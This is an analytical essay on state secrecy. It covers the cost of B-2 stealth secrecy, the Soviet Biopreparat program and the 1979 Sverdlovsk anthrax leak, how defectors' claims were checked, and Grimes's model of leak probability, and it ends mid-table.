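The Air Force ranked its priorities for the B-2 as security, performance, schedule and cost, in that order. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost, and Mahnken estimates 10 to 15 percent. The program cost $44.7 billion, so secrecy accounted for roughly $4 billion to $6 billion if those percentages held throughout. New employees drew pay for weeks or months while investigators checked their backgrounds. Suppliers sent parts to phony addresses, and unmarked trucks collected them at night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Debut of Secret Plane*.

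Secrecy also caused problems that were harder to see, because it kept colleagues apart. Both firms owed much of their success to having designers and production workers in the same building, where a machinist could tell an engineer that nobody could make the part he had drawn. On the B-2, classification put a barrier between the two groups. Classification may have hampered intelligence work as well. Richelson found that a drawing of a stealth aircraft in the top-secret American estimate of 1985 came from *Aviation Week* and looked little like the real aircraft.

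DARPA and the Air Force kept Lockheed and Northrop strictly apart so that they would compete. They broke this rule once, after Lockheed proposed a flying wing (an aircraft without a separate body). DARPA officials hinted to Northrop that it should consider one too, and Northrop later used the idea for the B-2.

Westwick also credits secrecy with protecting small teams from their own companies' bureaucracy, government auditors and members of Congress. Have Blue flew 20 months after Lockheed got the contract, and the F-117 took 31 months. But the B-2, whose secrecy was even stricter, did not fly until July 1989, nearly eight years after Northrop won the contract, and Northrop's engineers complained about auditors throughout. The B-2 was a much larger and more complicated aircraft, so the speed of the earlier projects was probably due at least as much to their small size as to their secrecy.

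### How Congress got the B-2's figures

In 1981 the House subcommittee wanted more secrecy. It had found that the official in charge of protecting the Pentagon's secrets did not have a list of them, and it recommended legal penalties like those in Britain's Official Secrets Act. Five years later the leaders of the full committee demanded that the Pentagon tell the public more.

The Wall Street Journal's *Shadowy Spending* (1985) described billions of dollars a year going to secret programs, mainly because of stealth aircraft. Collier writes that only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programs, and that they had to persuade the others to vote for money whose purpose they could not explain. Senator John Glenn warned Weinberger that hiding the B-2's cost was "eroding congressional support for the program."

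In 1986 Les Aspin, the committee's Democratic chairman, and William Dickinson, its senior Republican, wrote to Weinberger asking for the most basic figures on the B-2 and a stealthy cruise missile. They accepted that some programs had to be secret but wanted as much of the defense effort as possible in the open. Weinberger released some of the figures, expecting that he would have to eventually, and that June the Air Force published a fact sheet with the bomber's overall cost. Congress then wrote disclosure requirements into the defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989, while directing that certain features of the aircraft remain classified. The reporting rules that resulted from this dispute are still law.

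The Pentagon had always had a weaker case for hiding the total cost than for hiding the shape of the aircraft. Moscow might have learned from a budget how seriously Washington took the project, but a budget would not have helped anyone design a radar. Secrecy also did not guarantee security. In August 1986 a panel chaired by Representative John Dingell exposed security lapses at Lockheed so serious that the Pentagon held back payments (The Press, *Pentagon holds back 'stealth' progress cash*, 1986).

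The Air Force displayed the B-2 in November 1988, before its first flight. The following year *Time* magazine reported Aspin's estimate that each bomber would cost more than a billion dollars. The Air Force had planned to buy 132 and ended up with 21. The end of the Cold War was the main reason, but knowing the price also made it easier for legislators to cut the order.

### Green and Long's theory

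In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long dispute the common scholarly view that governments gain little by revealing secret capabilities. That view fits a crisis or a war, when the capability may be needed within days. In a peacetime rivalry lasting decades, an impressive weapon may never be used in battle, but revealing it can influence the rival's leaders, the government's own allies and its voters year after year.

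The table compares stealth with the earlier cases using Green and Long's two tests: whether the holder could replace the capability and whether the adversary could counter it.

| Capability | Could the United States replace it? | Could the Soviets counter it? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming Soviet command systems (CANOPY WING) | Not easily | Fairly easily | Hid it |
| Tracking missile submarines in the 1960s | Only after years of work | Yes, with quieter submarines | Hid it |
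| Intercepting air defense radio, 1983 | Yes | Slowly and at some expense | Revealed it |
| Stealth aircraft in the 1980s | Not easily | Only by rebuilding much of their radar network | Announced it but hid the methods |

The main case in their article is submarine tracking, where the right choice about what to hide changed over time. Early Soviet submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast to fire their missiles. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that as missile ranges grew, the submarines withdrew to protected waters near home, and American officials had to reconsider what to hide.

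Stealth falls between the two extremes. An F-117 still returned only a tiny radar echo after the Soviets knew about it, whereas a broken cipher is useless once the enemy changes it. The United States had reason to hide stealth because it would be hard to replace, and reason to show it because any Soviet response would be slow. Revealing the effect while hiding the method therefore fits the theory well.

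Green and Long think deception helped. In 1981 French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, documents showing what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal. The CIA could then plant false information where Soviet agents were looking, and one of the campaign's chief architects has said that some of it concerned stealth. In 1986 an American officer helped trap a Soviet air attaché who was seeking stealth secrets. By 1988 the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system designed to defeat stealth.

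Deception probably did little to keep the Soviets from countering American stealth aircraft. The evidence for the deception campaign comes largely from a participant, and the CIA believed in 1988 that the Soviets had a good understanding of American stealth programs. Replacing their radars was expensive and slow, which is enough to explain why the Soviets had no effective counter.

The theory explains why announcing stealth was reasonable better than it explains the 1980 decision to do so. Brown and Perry testified about leaks and damage control, and the subcommittee's findings were about an election. Neither the testimony nor the findings described a careful analysis of how the Soviets could respond. Such analysis came later in the decade.

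Holmes accepts the argument but adds that a completely hidden weapon may perform badly because its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the separate danger that a revealed technology will spread to other countries.

Combat revealed more about the F-117 than official announcements had. It saw brief action in Panama in 1989, then flew extensively against Iraq in 1991 without a loss, though government auditors found that between 41 and 60 percent of its bombs hit their targets, not the 80 percent the Pentagon claimed. In 1999 a Serbian missile crew shot one down near Belgrade, and Serbia reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia. Rivals with such fragments still had to learn how to manufacture the aircraft. Its radar-absorbing materials behaved differently depending on temperature, pressure and humidity,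 and Westwick believes that a lack of the factory-floor skill needed to work with them has held other countries back.

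## Biopreparat: the Soviet biological weapons program behind a treaty

Harold Brown could tell reporters about stealth aircraft because no treaty forbade them, but the Soviet Union could never have announced its biological weapons because it had promised other countries that it would not have any. It hid a program the size of an industry, and Western governments learned the program's scale only when one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

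### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program and limited further work to defense. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". They must also destroy any biological weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use.

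The ban therefore depends largely on purpose. A laboratory may study a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and an inspector could have trouble telling the two apart. The treaty also did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments agreed to do without them because they thought biological weapons had little military value. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

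The Soviet program began in the 1920s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Moscow was starting a massive expansion of the program when it signed the treaty.

### Medicines as cover

The standard history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former participants and read papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee. They trace the program's expansion partly to Yury Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist in the Academy of Sciences. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because the party had suppressed it for decades. Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the new genetic engineering methods had military uses, so that military money could rebuild Soviet biology.

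The Soviet army already had its own biological institutes when the government set up Biopreparat as a civilian organization in 1973–74. According to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real job was to manage a top-secret program code-named Ferment, which applied genetic engineering to weapons. Biopreparat also made medicines and vaccines, which provided an innocent explanation for its factories, equipment orders and scientists' foreign contacts.

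Security officers prepared further cover stories, which they called legends, for people inside the program. Outsiders heard that an institute worked on drugs or farm pests. Employees with some clearance were told that this was a cover, and that the institute was really developing defenses against a biological attack by the West. The treaty allowed defensive work, and this second story gave employees who saw through the first a patriotic explanation to believe. Only those with the highest clearance knew about the weapons.

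According to a review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quoted on the website of the bookseller Abbey's, the program employed as many as 65,000 people, about half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. Biopreparat ran about 40 sites, according to one of its former managers. Most of the program's employees could not have revealed the secret because they did not know it. Soviet diplomats who denied the program's existence at arms control meetings often did not know about it either.

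### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax, a disease that usually affects livestock. A military microbiology plant called Compound 19 stood nearby. The army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and those authorities might have saved more lives if they had known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Laboratory tests identified the disease only on 11 April, a week after the first patient fell ill.

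The authorities had chosen to blame tainted meat, and much of what they did next fitted that explanation. They put up posters warning against uninspected meat, and at checkpoints they confiscated and burned any that came into the city from the south. But they also washed down trees and buildings and vaccinated tens of thousands of people. The KGB, the Soviet security service, took away the hospital records.

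The news reached the West within months. In January 1980, an émigré magazine in Frankfurt reported an epidemic, and in March the *New York Times* put it on the front page while treaty members were in Geneva for their first review conference. American officials believed that anthrax had escaped from the plant. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat.

The Reagan administration damaged its credibility in 1981, when it accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, found with his colleagues that the samples were bee droppings. After that, many scientists were slow to trust the US government's claims about Sverdlovsk.

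Meselson repeatedly asked to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. His draft memorandum *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) describes how he renewed the request through Martin Kaplan of the Pugwash Conferences, an international scientists' group. The Soviets instead invited him to Moscow to meet four doctors who had worked on the outbreak. In 1988 two of the doctors came to the United States and presented detailed figures. Meselson and the colleagues who heard them were among the people best able to judge the Soviet cover story, and they found it plausible, at least for a time, though they wanted more evidence.

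### How the dates and places gave the plant away

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The hospital records were gone, so the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. The Russian government had used KGB papers to list 68 dead so that it could compensate their families. Two pathologists had kept notes on 42 autopsies, and the team read names and dates off gravestones. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, led interviews with families and survivors. The investigators had worried about how people would receive them, but Meselson told Brickley, in *Matthew Meselson*, that "Everybody gave them tea and cake."

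Their argument, set out by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, has four steps.

1. They found both the home and the workplace of 66 patients and marked where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty fell in a narrow strip that ran four kilometers from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
2. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so these men could not have been infected there earlier. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April.
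3. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between those dates the wind blew along the strip, away from the plant, only on 2 April. For the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.
4. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages that lay on the same line, as far as 50 kilometers beyond the city.

Meat sold around a city would not have sickened people along one straight line, let alone a line that matched the wind direction on a particular day.

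| | Soviet doctors, 1988 | Meselson's team, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Human cases | 96 | 77 that the team could list |
| Deaths | 64 | 66 |
| Route of infection | 79 by eating meat, 17 through the skin | Almost all by breathing |
| Role of the livestock | Source of the outbreak | Victims of the same cloud |

"This is definitive proof," Meselson told reporters, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. The evidence proved that anthrax had escaped from the plant but did not show that the plant was making weapons, and the paper said that the activities there were still unknown. Officers at Compound 19 had told Russian journalists that they were working on a better vaccine, which the treaty would have allowed. Establishing the plant's purpose required information from an insider.

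### Pasechnik and the quiet protest

Western governments got their first senior source from inside the program ten years after the outbreak. Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that supposedly developed pure biological products for medicine. He contacted the British during a business trip to France in October 1989, and they flew him to England and questioned him for months.

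Washington had accused Moscow of violating the treaty since 1984, but its analysts had focused on army sites. Pasechnik told the British that the civilian network was also part of the program. According to an often-repeated figure, the whole program was ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought. The army's work had been under suspicion since 1980 at the latest, but Biopreparat had hidden its role for about sixteen years.

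The British and Americans kept Pasechnik's revelations secret because Mikhail Gorbachev was negotiating with them over German unification and cuts in nuclear weapons, and a public scandal might have weakened him or wrecked the agreements. In May 1990 their ambassadors in Moscow protested privately to one of his aides, and Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush raised the matter with him in person soon afterward. Other members of the treaty, whom the Soviet Union had also deceived, did not learn what Pasechnik had said.

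Nobody has settled how much Gorbachev knew before then. After the protest, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent him a memorandum on the program. The memorandum survives among the papers of a Central Committee official. Gorbachev denied any violation but offered to let the two governments see for themselves.

### Visits in both directions

In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Ken Alibek (then called Kanatjan Alibekov), the organization's first deputy director, helped prepare for the visit. He later wrote that the hosts stalled with long speeches, slow drives and heavy drinking. They closed off some rooms and answered awkward questions with prepared cover stories. At one site a scientist mentioned research on a virus that his institute had no authority to keep, and his superiors hurriedly contradicted him.

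The visitors found no weapons, but they thought the size of the sites and some of the equipment did not fit the stated work. Without Pasechnik, they would not have known which institutes to ask for. Even with his information, they left strongly suspecting a weapons program but without a Soviet admission.

That December a Soviet team that included Alibek toured four American sites, among them former weapons facilities. He saw derelict buildings and medical laboratories and concluded that the American program had ended. By his account, the military officers on the team reported the opposite because the general staff needed an American threat to justify its own work. Alibek resigned soon afterward and moved to the United States in 1992.

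### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral process

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. As Russia's president, he confirmed in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons program, and ordered an end to it. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

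Yeltsin did not control the people who had run the program. A general from the chemical troops headed the committee he created to oversee disarmament. The general soon expressed doubt that the anthrax had come from the plant and promised his own investigation, but its results had not appeared when Meselson's paper came out two years later.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on a series of visits known as the trilateral process. Teams could go to any non-military biological site, and the three governments would then work out rules for military ones. British and American experts saw several Russian plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams visited Western sites, including plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, and claimed to find suspicious features.

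The talks then stalled over access to the military sites and had ended by about 1996. Russia never opened the army's institutes, which had been part of the program since long before Biopreparat existed. Russian officers wanted every concession to apply equally to the West, including private companies that had nothing to do with weapons. The United States did not push very hard, since it also needed Yeltsin's cooperation on securing thousands of nuclear warheads.

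### How far to trust Alibek

Alibek was the most senior person to leave the program. American officials questioned him in private for years before he went on television in 1998 and published a memoir, *Biohazard*, in 1999. He told the officials that the army had held large stocks, that some factories were ready to switch to making weapons in a war, and that planners had considered attacks on American cities as well as battlefields. Many Western analysts had doubted the last point.

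Alibek's account is best supported on Biopreparat itself. Pasechnik had independently described the same organization three years earlier, and Igor Domaradsky, a biologist who had helped to set it up, later described it in a memoir published in Russia. In 1995 American officials toured the plant Alibek had once directed at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, and found a weapons factory on the scale he had claimed. The United States later paid to dismantle it.

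Ken Alibek's account is less reliable on events he knew only secondhand. He dated the Sverdlovsk accident to the last Friday of March 1979, when a worker supposedly removed a filter and nobody replaced it. That was 30 March, three days before the reservists who fell ill arrived and the wind blew along the strip where most victims lived or worked. The filter story may still be true, but he was not at the plant and must have heard it from someone. He also suspected, from records he had read as a student, that the Soviet army had spread disease among German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. Eric Croddy and Sarka Krcalova argued in *Military Medicine* in 2001 that the epidemic was natural.

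Alibek also stood to gain if the threat seemed bigger, because he went on to run companies that won American biodefense contracts. These concerns do not put the main facts in doubt, but a claim about work he did not supervise deserves much less weight if he is the only source. The same caution applies to everyone else who talked, because the program was compartmentalized and none of them saw all of it. Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that before Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, knowledge of the program came from a few sources, many of them flawed.

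### What the United States says now

The State Department (2025) assessed in April that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the treaty. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it, and has developed it since. It cites expensive renovation at the army's former virus center near Moscow, a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, and Russia's annual declarations that it has "nothing new to declare".

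The published evidence is weaker than this firm judgment suggests. Renovation and secrecy would also fit a defensive program run by habitually secretive people, and the department keeps any stronger evidence classified. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012, writing that the Defense Ministry kept a "residual ability" to maintain the program "to an unknown extent" (quoted by Theriot in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*).

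The treaty still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on verification, and the subject stayed off the agenda until 2022, when members created a working group. By late August 2026 they had agreed, or nearly agreed, on 93.5 percent of a text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but the part on verification is a list of topics for further discussion. The group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. Meanwhile, governments can only ask each other for information. The State Department sent Moscow a formal request after an employee of a Russian plague institute died in the autumn of 2026 and officials gave conflicting accounts.

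### What the hidden weapons achieved

Soviet biological weapons deterred nobody while they were secret, and the country's leaders could not reveal them without admitting that they had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. They had to keep denying the program, even while doctors in Sverdlovsk were treating victims of the 1979 anthrax leak.

Secrecy kept the United States from restarting its own program or spending heavily on vaccines, so for nearly two decades the Soviet Union had a capability that its rival lacked. But it is hard to see what use this advantage was. The Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads to threaten cities with, and a biological attack on the United States would have risked a nuclear reply. Very little is known about how the general staff planned to use the weapons.

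Soviet officials told one another that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons program after falsely renouncing it, and American intelligence may have encouraged this idea. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's finding that American operatives spread false stories of a continuing secret program after 1969. The two historians think Soviet officials increased anthrax production because they believed the United States was producing it too. If so, the false stories helped enlarge an arsenal aimed at the United States.

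The belief does not fully explain the Soviet program. The program was forty years old by 1969, Ovchinnikov had scientific reasons for wanting it to grow, and if Alibek is right, the officers who toured the derelict American sites in 1991 reported a threat anyway. By then the American program was at least as much an excuse as a motive. But any Soviet leader who sincerely wondered whether Nixon had kept his word could not check, because his own government had refused to allow inspections.

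## Defectors and other insiders who exposed secret weapons programs

Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons program from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik. Moscow had earlier learned the design of the atomic bomb from two insiders, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. These cases suggest that insiders are the greatest risk to a secret, but nobody has properly counted how secrets come out.

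Outsiders have sometimes detected secret weapons programs without an insider's help. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site that South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari desert. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analyzed North Korean plutonium and found that the country had extracted it on several occasions, not once as it claimed. More often, a photograph or an import record made outsiders suspicious, and an insider told them what a building was for.

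### A cipher clerk in Ottawa

Igor Gouzenko enciphered and deciphered telegrams for the military attaché at the Soviet embassy in Canada. In August 1945 Moscow ordered him home. Over the next few weeks he turned down the corners of the papers he wanted and left them in the files. On the evening of 5 September he walked out with 109 documents about Soviet espionage.

A newspaper sent Igor Gouzenko away, and he spent the next day going from office to office with his wife and child without finding help. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Igor Gouzenko*, Prime Minister Mackenzie King suspected his motives and wanted to avoid anything Moscow might consider unfriendly. That night four men from the Soviet embassy broke into Gouzenko's apartment while the family hid with a neighbor. The next morning the police took the family into protective custody.

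A royal commission then checked the papers against evidence independent of Gouzenko. A handwriting expert identified a Canadian radio researcher's writing in some of the notes. Officials found the original of another paper, on filling shells with explosive, in a secret government file, and the employee who had copied it admitted doing so. One Soviet note described a downpour during a street-corner meeting on 25 August, and Ottawa's rain gauge had recorded its heaviest rain of the month that evening. Another correctly mentioned that two of the agents had recently become fathers.

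Police arrested 21 people, and the courts convicted 11. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist on the atomic project in Canada, was among those convicted, having confessed to passing on information and samples of uranium. The documents were strong evidence that the spy network existed, but weaker evidence of what each person behind a code name had done. A court acquitted Israel Halperin, a mathematician who appeared in the documents as "Bacon". The police found Klaus Fuchs's name in Halperin's address book, but nobody followed it up in time, and Fuchs went on spying until 1949.

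The affair became public in February 1946 and turned many Canadians and Americans against their wartime ally. It also helped members of the US Congress who wanted to stop sharing atomic information, even with Britain. Canada's intelligence service released 818 pages in 2018, after a request for the embassy documents, according to Canada Declassified, an online archive at the University of Toronto.

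### Photographs from Dimona

American spy planes photographed Israel's reactor near Dimona during its construction in the late 1950s. Israel first called the site a textile plant, then a research center. American scientists visited several times in the 1960s but never found the underground plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. By the 1970s American intelligence believed that Israel had nuclear weapons, though it had little idea how many.

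Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician in the underground plant until 1985 and secretly took about sixty photographs there. In 1986 he offered his story to the *Sunday Times* of London. The paper had published extracts from forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, believing them real, so it checked his account carefully. It had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, question him at length.

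By Vanunu's figures, the plant produced about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for roughly ten bombs. A reactor of this kind makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At its official power of 26 megawatts, running 300 days a year, Dimona would have made only about 8 kilograms. So either Vanunu was wrong or Israel had raised the reactor's power to well over 100 megawatts. The Sunday Times accepted the second explanation and estimated that Israel had 100 to 200 weapons. A week after the story appeared, Francis Perrin, a former head of France's atomic agency, confirmed that France had helped build the plutonium plant.

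Later public estimates have mostly been around 90 warheads, below the paper's range. Vanunu knew firsthand what went on in his building, but the total depended on how hard the reactor had run for twenty years, which he could not have observed.

Israel's response supported Vanunu's story, since a government would be unlikely to go to such trouble over a man who had made everything up. Before the article came out on 5 October, an Israeli agent calling herself Cindy persuaded him to travel to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. He was tried in secret and sentenced to 18 years in prison, nearly 12 of which he spent in solitary confinement. Most of the governments that received his proof already knew about the weapons and preferred not to say so. No inspections followed, and the United States did not change its policy. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having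 nuclear weapons.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995 after a family feud. UN inspectors had already made Iraq admit part of its biological weapons program, although his defection is often described as the moment the world learned of it. The inspectors had found that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. On 1 July Rolf Ekeus, the chief inspector, announced that Baghdad had begun to explain what had happened to it, as Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported. Iraq then admitted that it had produced germs for war but denied loading them into weapons.

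The defection ended that denial within days, before Kamel had told the inspectors anything. Iraq withdrew its declaration, admitted to having made biological weapons, and dropped a threat to stop cooperating, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. On 20 August Iraqi officials led Ekeus to a chicken farm full of documents, which they said Kamel had hidden there. The inspectors' report that December (United Nations, 1995) said that these papers and the new admissions had spared them a great deal of inspection work. The Iraqi government apparently assumed that Kamel would reveal everything, and chose to speak first and blame him.

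Ekeus met Kamel in Amman and told reporters that Kamel had been "in charge of all programmes" (Reuters (1995)). Kamel told him that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In a letter that the United Nations (1995) circulated that October, Iraq's government also insisted that it had kept none since the end of 1991. Few people believed the government, because it had lied for four years.

When American officials argued for war in 2002 and 2003, they cited Kamel's defection as proof that inspectors could miss hidden weapons, but left out his statement that the weapons were gone. Kamel could not object because he had died within days of returning to Iraq in February 1996, after Saddam promised to pardon him. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led search team, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its banned weapons in the early 1990s.

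### Curveball

Kamel's defection made it easier to believe that Iraq was hiding something else. An Iraqi general had also told inspectors in 1995 that his country had once considered putting biological production on trucks. So when an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany claimed to have worked on such trucks, his story seemed to fit.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks, and the Germans sent about a hundred reports from his questioning to the US Defense Intelligence Agency. They would not let American officers interview him, so Washington worked from translations, and his handlers warned that they could not confirm what he said. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell nonetheless described the trucks to the UN Security Council, showed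 drawings of them, and suggested that Iraq had as many as 18.

Curveball, an Iraqi defector, had named a building that trucks carrying biological weapons laboratories supposedly drove in and out of. UN inspectors visited it a few days after Powell's speech and found a wall blocking the route. The war began the next month. Investigators later learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said he began working on the trucks. Two trailers that American officials first presented as mobile laboratories had probably made hydrogen for weather balloons. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

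Powell's other sources made the story look better supported than it was. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled one of them, a second defector, a fabricator, but the people preparing the speech had not received the warning.

### Who exposed Natanz?

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The council is the political arm of the People's Mujahedin, which the United States then listed as a terrorist organization. The council attributed the information to its own network inside Iran.

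Many analysts doubt this. Some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence found the site and used the group to publicize it, and American agencies seem to have been watching Natanz by satellite already. The group also wrongly described Natanz as a plant for making reactor fuel, when Iran was building halls for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The correct public explanation came from outsiders, when an American research institute published satellite pictures that December and suggested the site was for enrichment. The files of one or more intelligence agencies probably identify the original source.

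The uncertainty mattered little because the group had named a place that inspectors could visit. IAEA inspectors went to Natanz in February 2003 and saw more than a hundred centrifuges in a pilot plant, with space underground for about 50,000. By November Iran had acknowledged that it had been working on centrifuges for 18 years. The exposure began a diplomatic dispute over Iran's nuclear program that has lasted ever since.

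### Telling good reports from bad

| Source | Evidence offered | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gouzenko, 1945 | 109 embassy documents | Handwriting, government files, weather records, confessions | Network confirmed, some individual cases failed |
| Vanunu, 1986 | About sixty photographs and production figures | Questioning by a physicist, French confirmation | Plant confirmed, number of weapons uncertain |
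| Kamel, 1995 | His testimony, and the papers Iraq released because he had left | Import records and inspections | Past program confirmed, his claim of destruction ignored but largely right |
| Curveball, 1999–2001 | His word | Little before the war, and the site contradicted him | False |
| Iranian opposition, 2002 | Names of sites | Satellite pictures and an IAEA visit | Sites confirmed, purpose of Natanz misdescribed |

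Motive is a poor guide to whether an insider is telling the truth. Curveball and the Iranian opposition both wanted to bring down a government, but only Curveball's central claim was false. Gouzenko wanted to stay in Canada, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Motive is more useful when a source makes a claim that harms his own cause. Kamel hoped to replace Saddam and needed foreign support, so he gained nothing by saying that Iraq had already destroyed its weapons, and that should have made his claim more credible.

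Documents help because they give investigators many small facts to check, as with the rain in Ottawa, but investigators also need to check that the documents are genuine. In March 2003 the IAEA showed that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. One carried the signature of a minister who had left office years before.

The most important factor was whether someone independent could check the claim and did so before anyone acted on it. Curveball's story about mobile laboratories was hard to disprove because inspectors who found none could suspect that they had been moved. But his story also included one fixed site, and a visit there exposed the problem in a day.

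### How long can a large group keep a secret?

These insiders were a tiny minority of the people who knew something. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (*PLOS ONE*, 2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how likely such a person is to come forward. He wanted to show that conspiracies as large as a faked moon landing would soon have been exposed.

Let *p* be the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that this person does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* people do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. So the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treats this number as the steady rate at which leaks occur at random. The chance that the secret has come out after *t* years is then

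L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals, assuming that each had an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's employees knew about it. This gives a *p* of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 in a million. A scandal over faulty forensic science at the FBI gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the secret-keepers.

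If 30,000 people know a secret, the chance that all of them keep quiet for one year is (1 − *p*)^30,000, or about 0.885 with *p* = 0.00000409. The yearly rate of leaks is therefore 0.115, or 1.15 over ten years, so the chance that the secret comes out in that time is 1 − exp(−1.15), or about 68 percent. At six years the chance would be exactly 50 percent, because Grimes set *p* to produce that result.

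Readers found an error within days of publication. Grimes had also modeled secrets whose keepers die off, and his curves for the chance of exposure rose and then fell. A cumulative chance cannot fall, because an exposed secret stays exposed. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, the commenter nmrqip (2016) compared the curves to dead patients coming back to life. That March, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that integrates the changing rate over time. The formula for a constant number of people did not change, so the example above is unaffected.

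The correction left another mistake in the formula, which treats a probability as a rate. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the formula gives even a secret shared by everyone on Earth a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. The mistake makes almost no difference for groups of a few thousand, but for larger groups the formula underestimates how quickly a secret would be exposed.

### Secrets that never came out

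The main objection is that Grimes estimated *p* only from secrets that came out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that nobody can correct for this because nobody can count the secrets still being kept. If, for every program like PRISM that came out within six years, nine of the same size did not, *p* would be about 0.6 in a million instead of 4, and the chance of exposure in the worked example would drop from 68 percent to 16.

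Grimes admitted that his sample might be biased but thought his other assumptions, especially the size of the groups, more than made up for it. The journalist Martin Robbins, in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), noted that the figure of 30,000 includes the agency's janitors, and that perhaps only hundreds or tens of people knew about PRISM. With 300 people, *p* would be a hundred times larger. The biased sample therefore makes *p* too high, while overcounting the people who knew makes it too low, and the data cannot show which error is bigger.

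Bletchley Park was not in the sample, so it can be used to test the formula. About 10,000 people knew something of the secret, and it stayed out of English-language books for about thirty years. Many said nothing even after that. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) reports that Good, a statistician who had been Alan Turing's assistant, revealed his work there only in 1976. The table applies the formula to Bletchley and other groups, using Grimes's lowest and highest estimates of *p*.

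| Group | People | Years | Chance of exposure, p = 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 30,000 | 10 | 68% | Over 99.9% |
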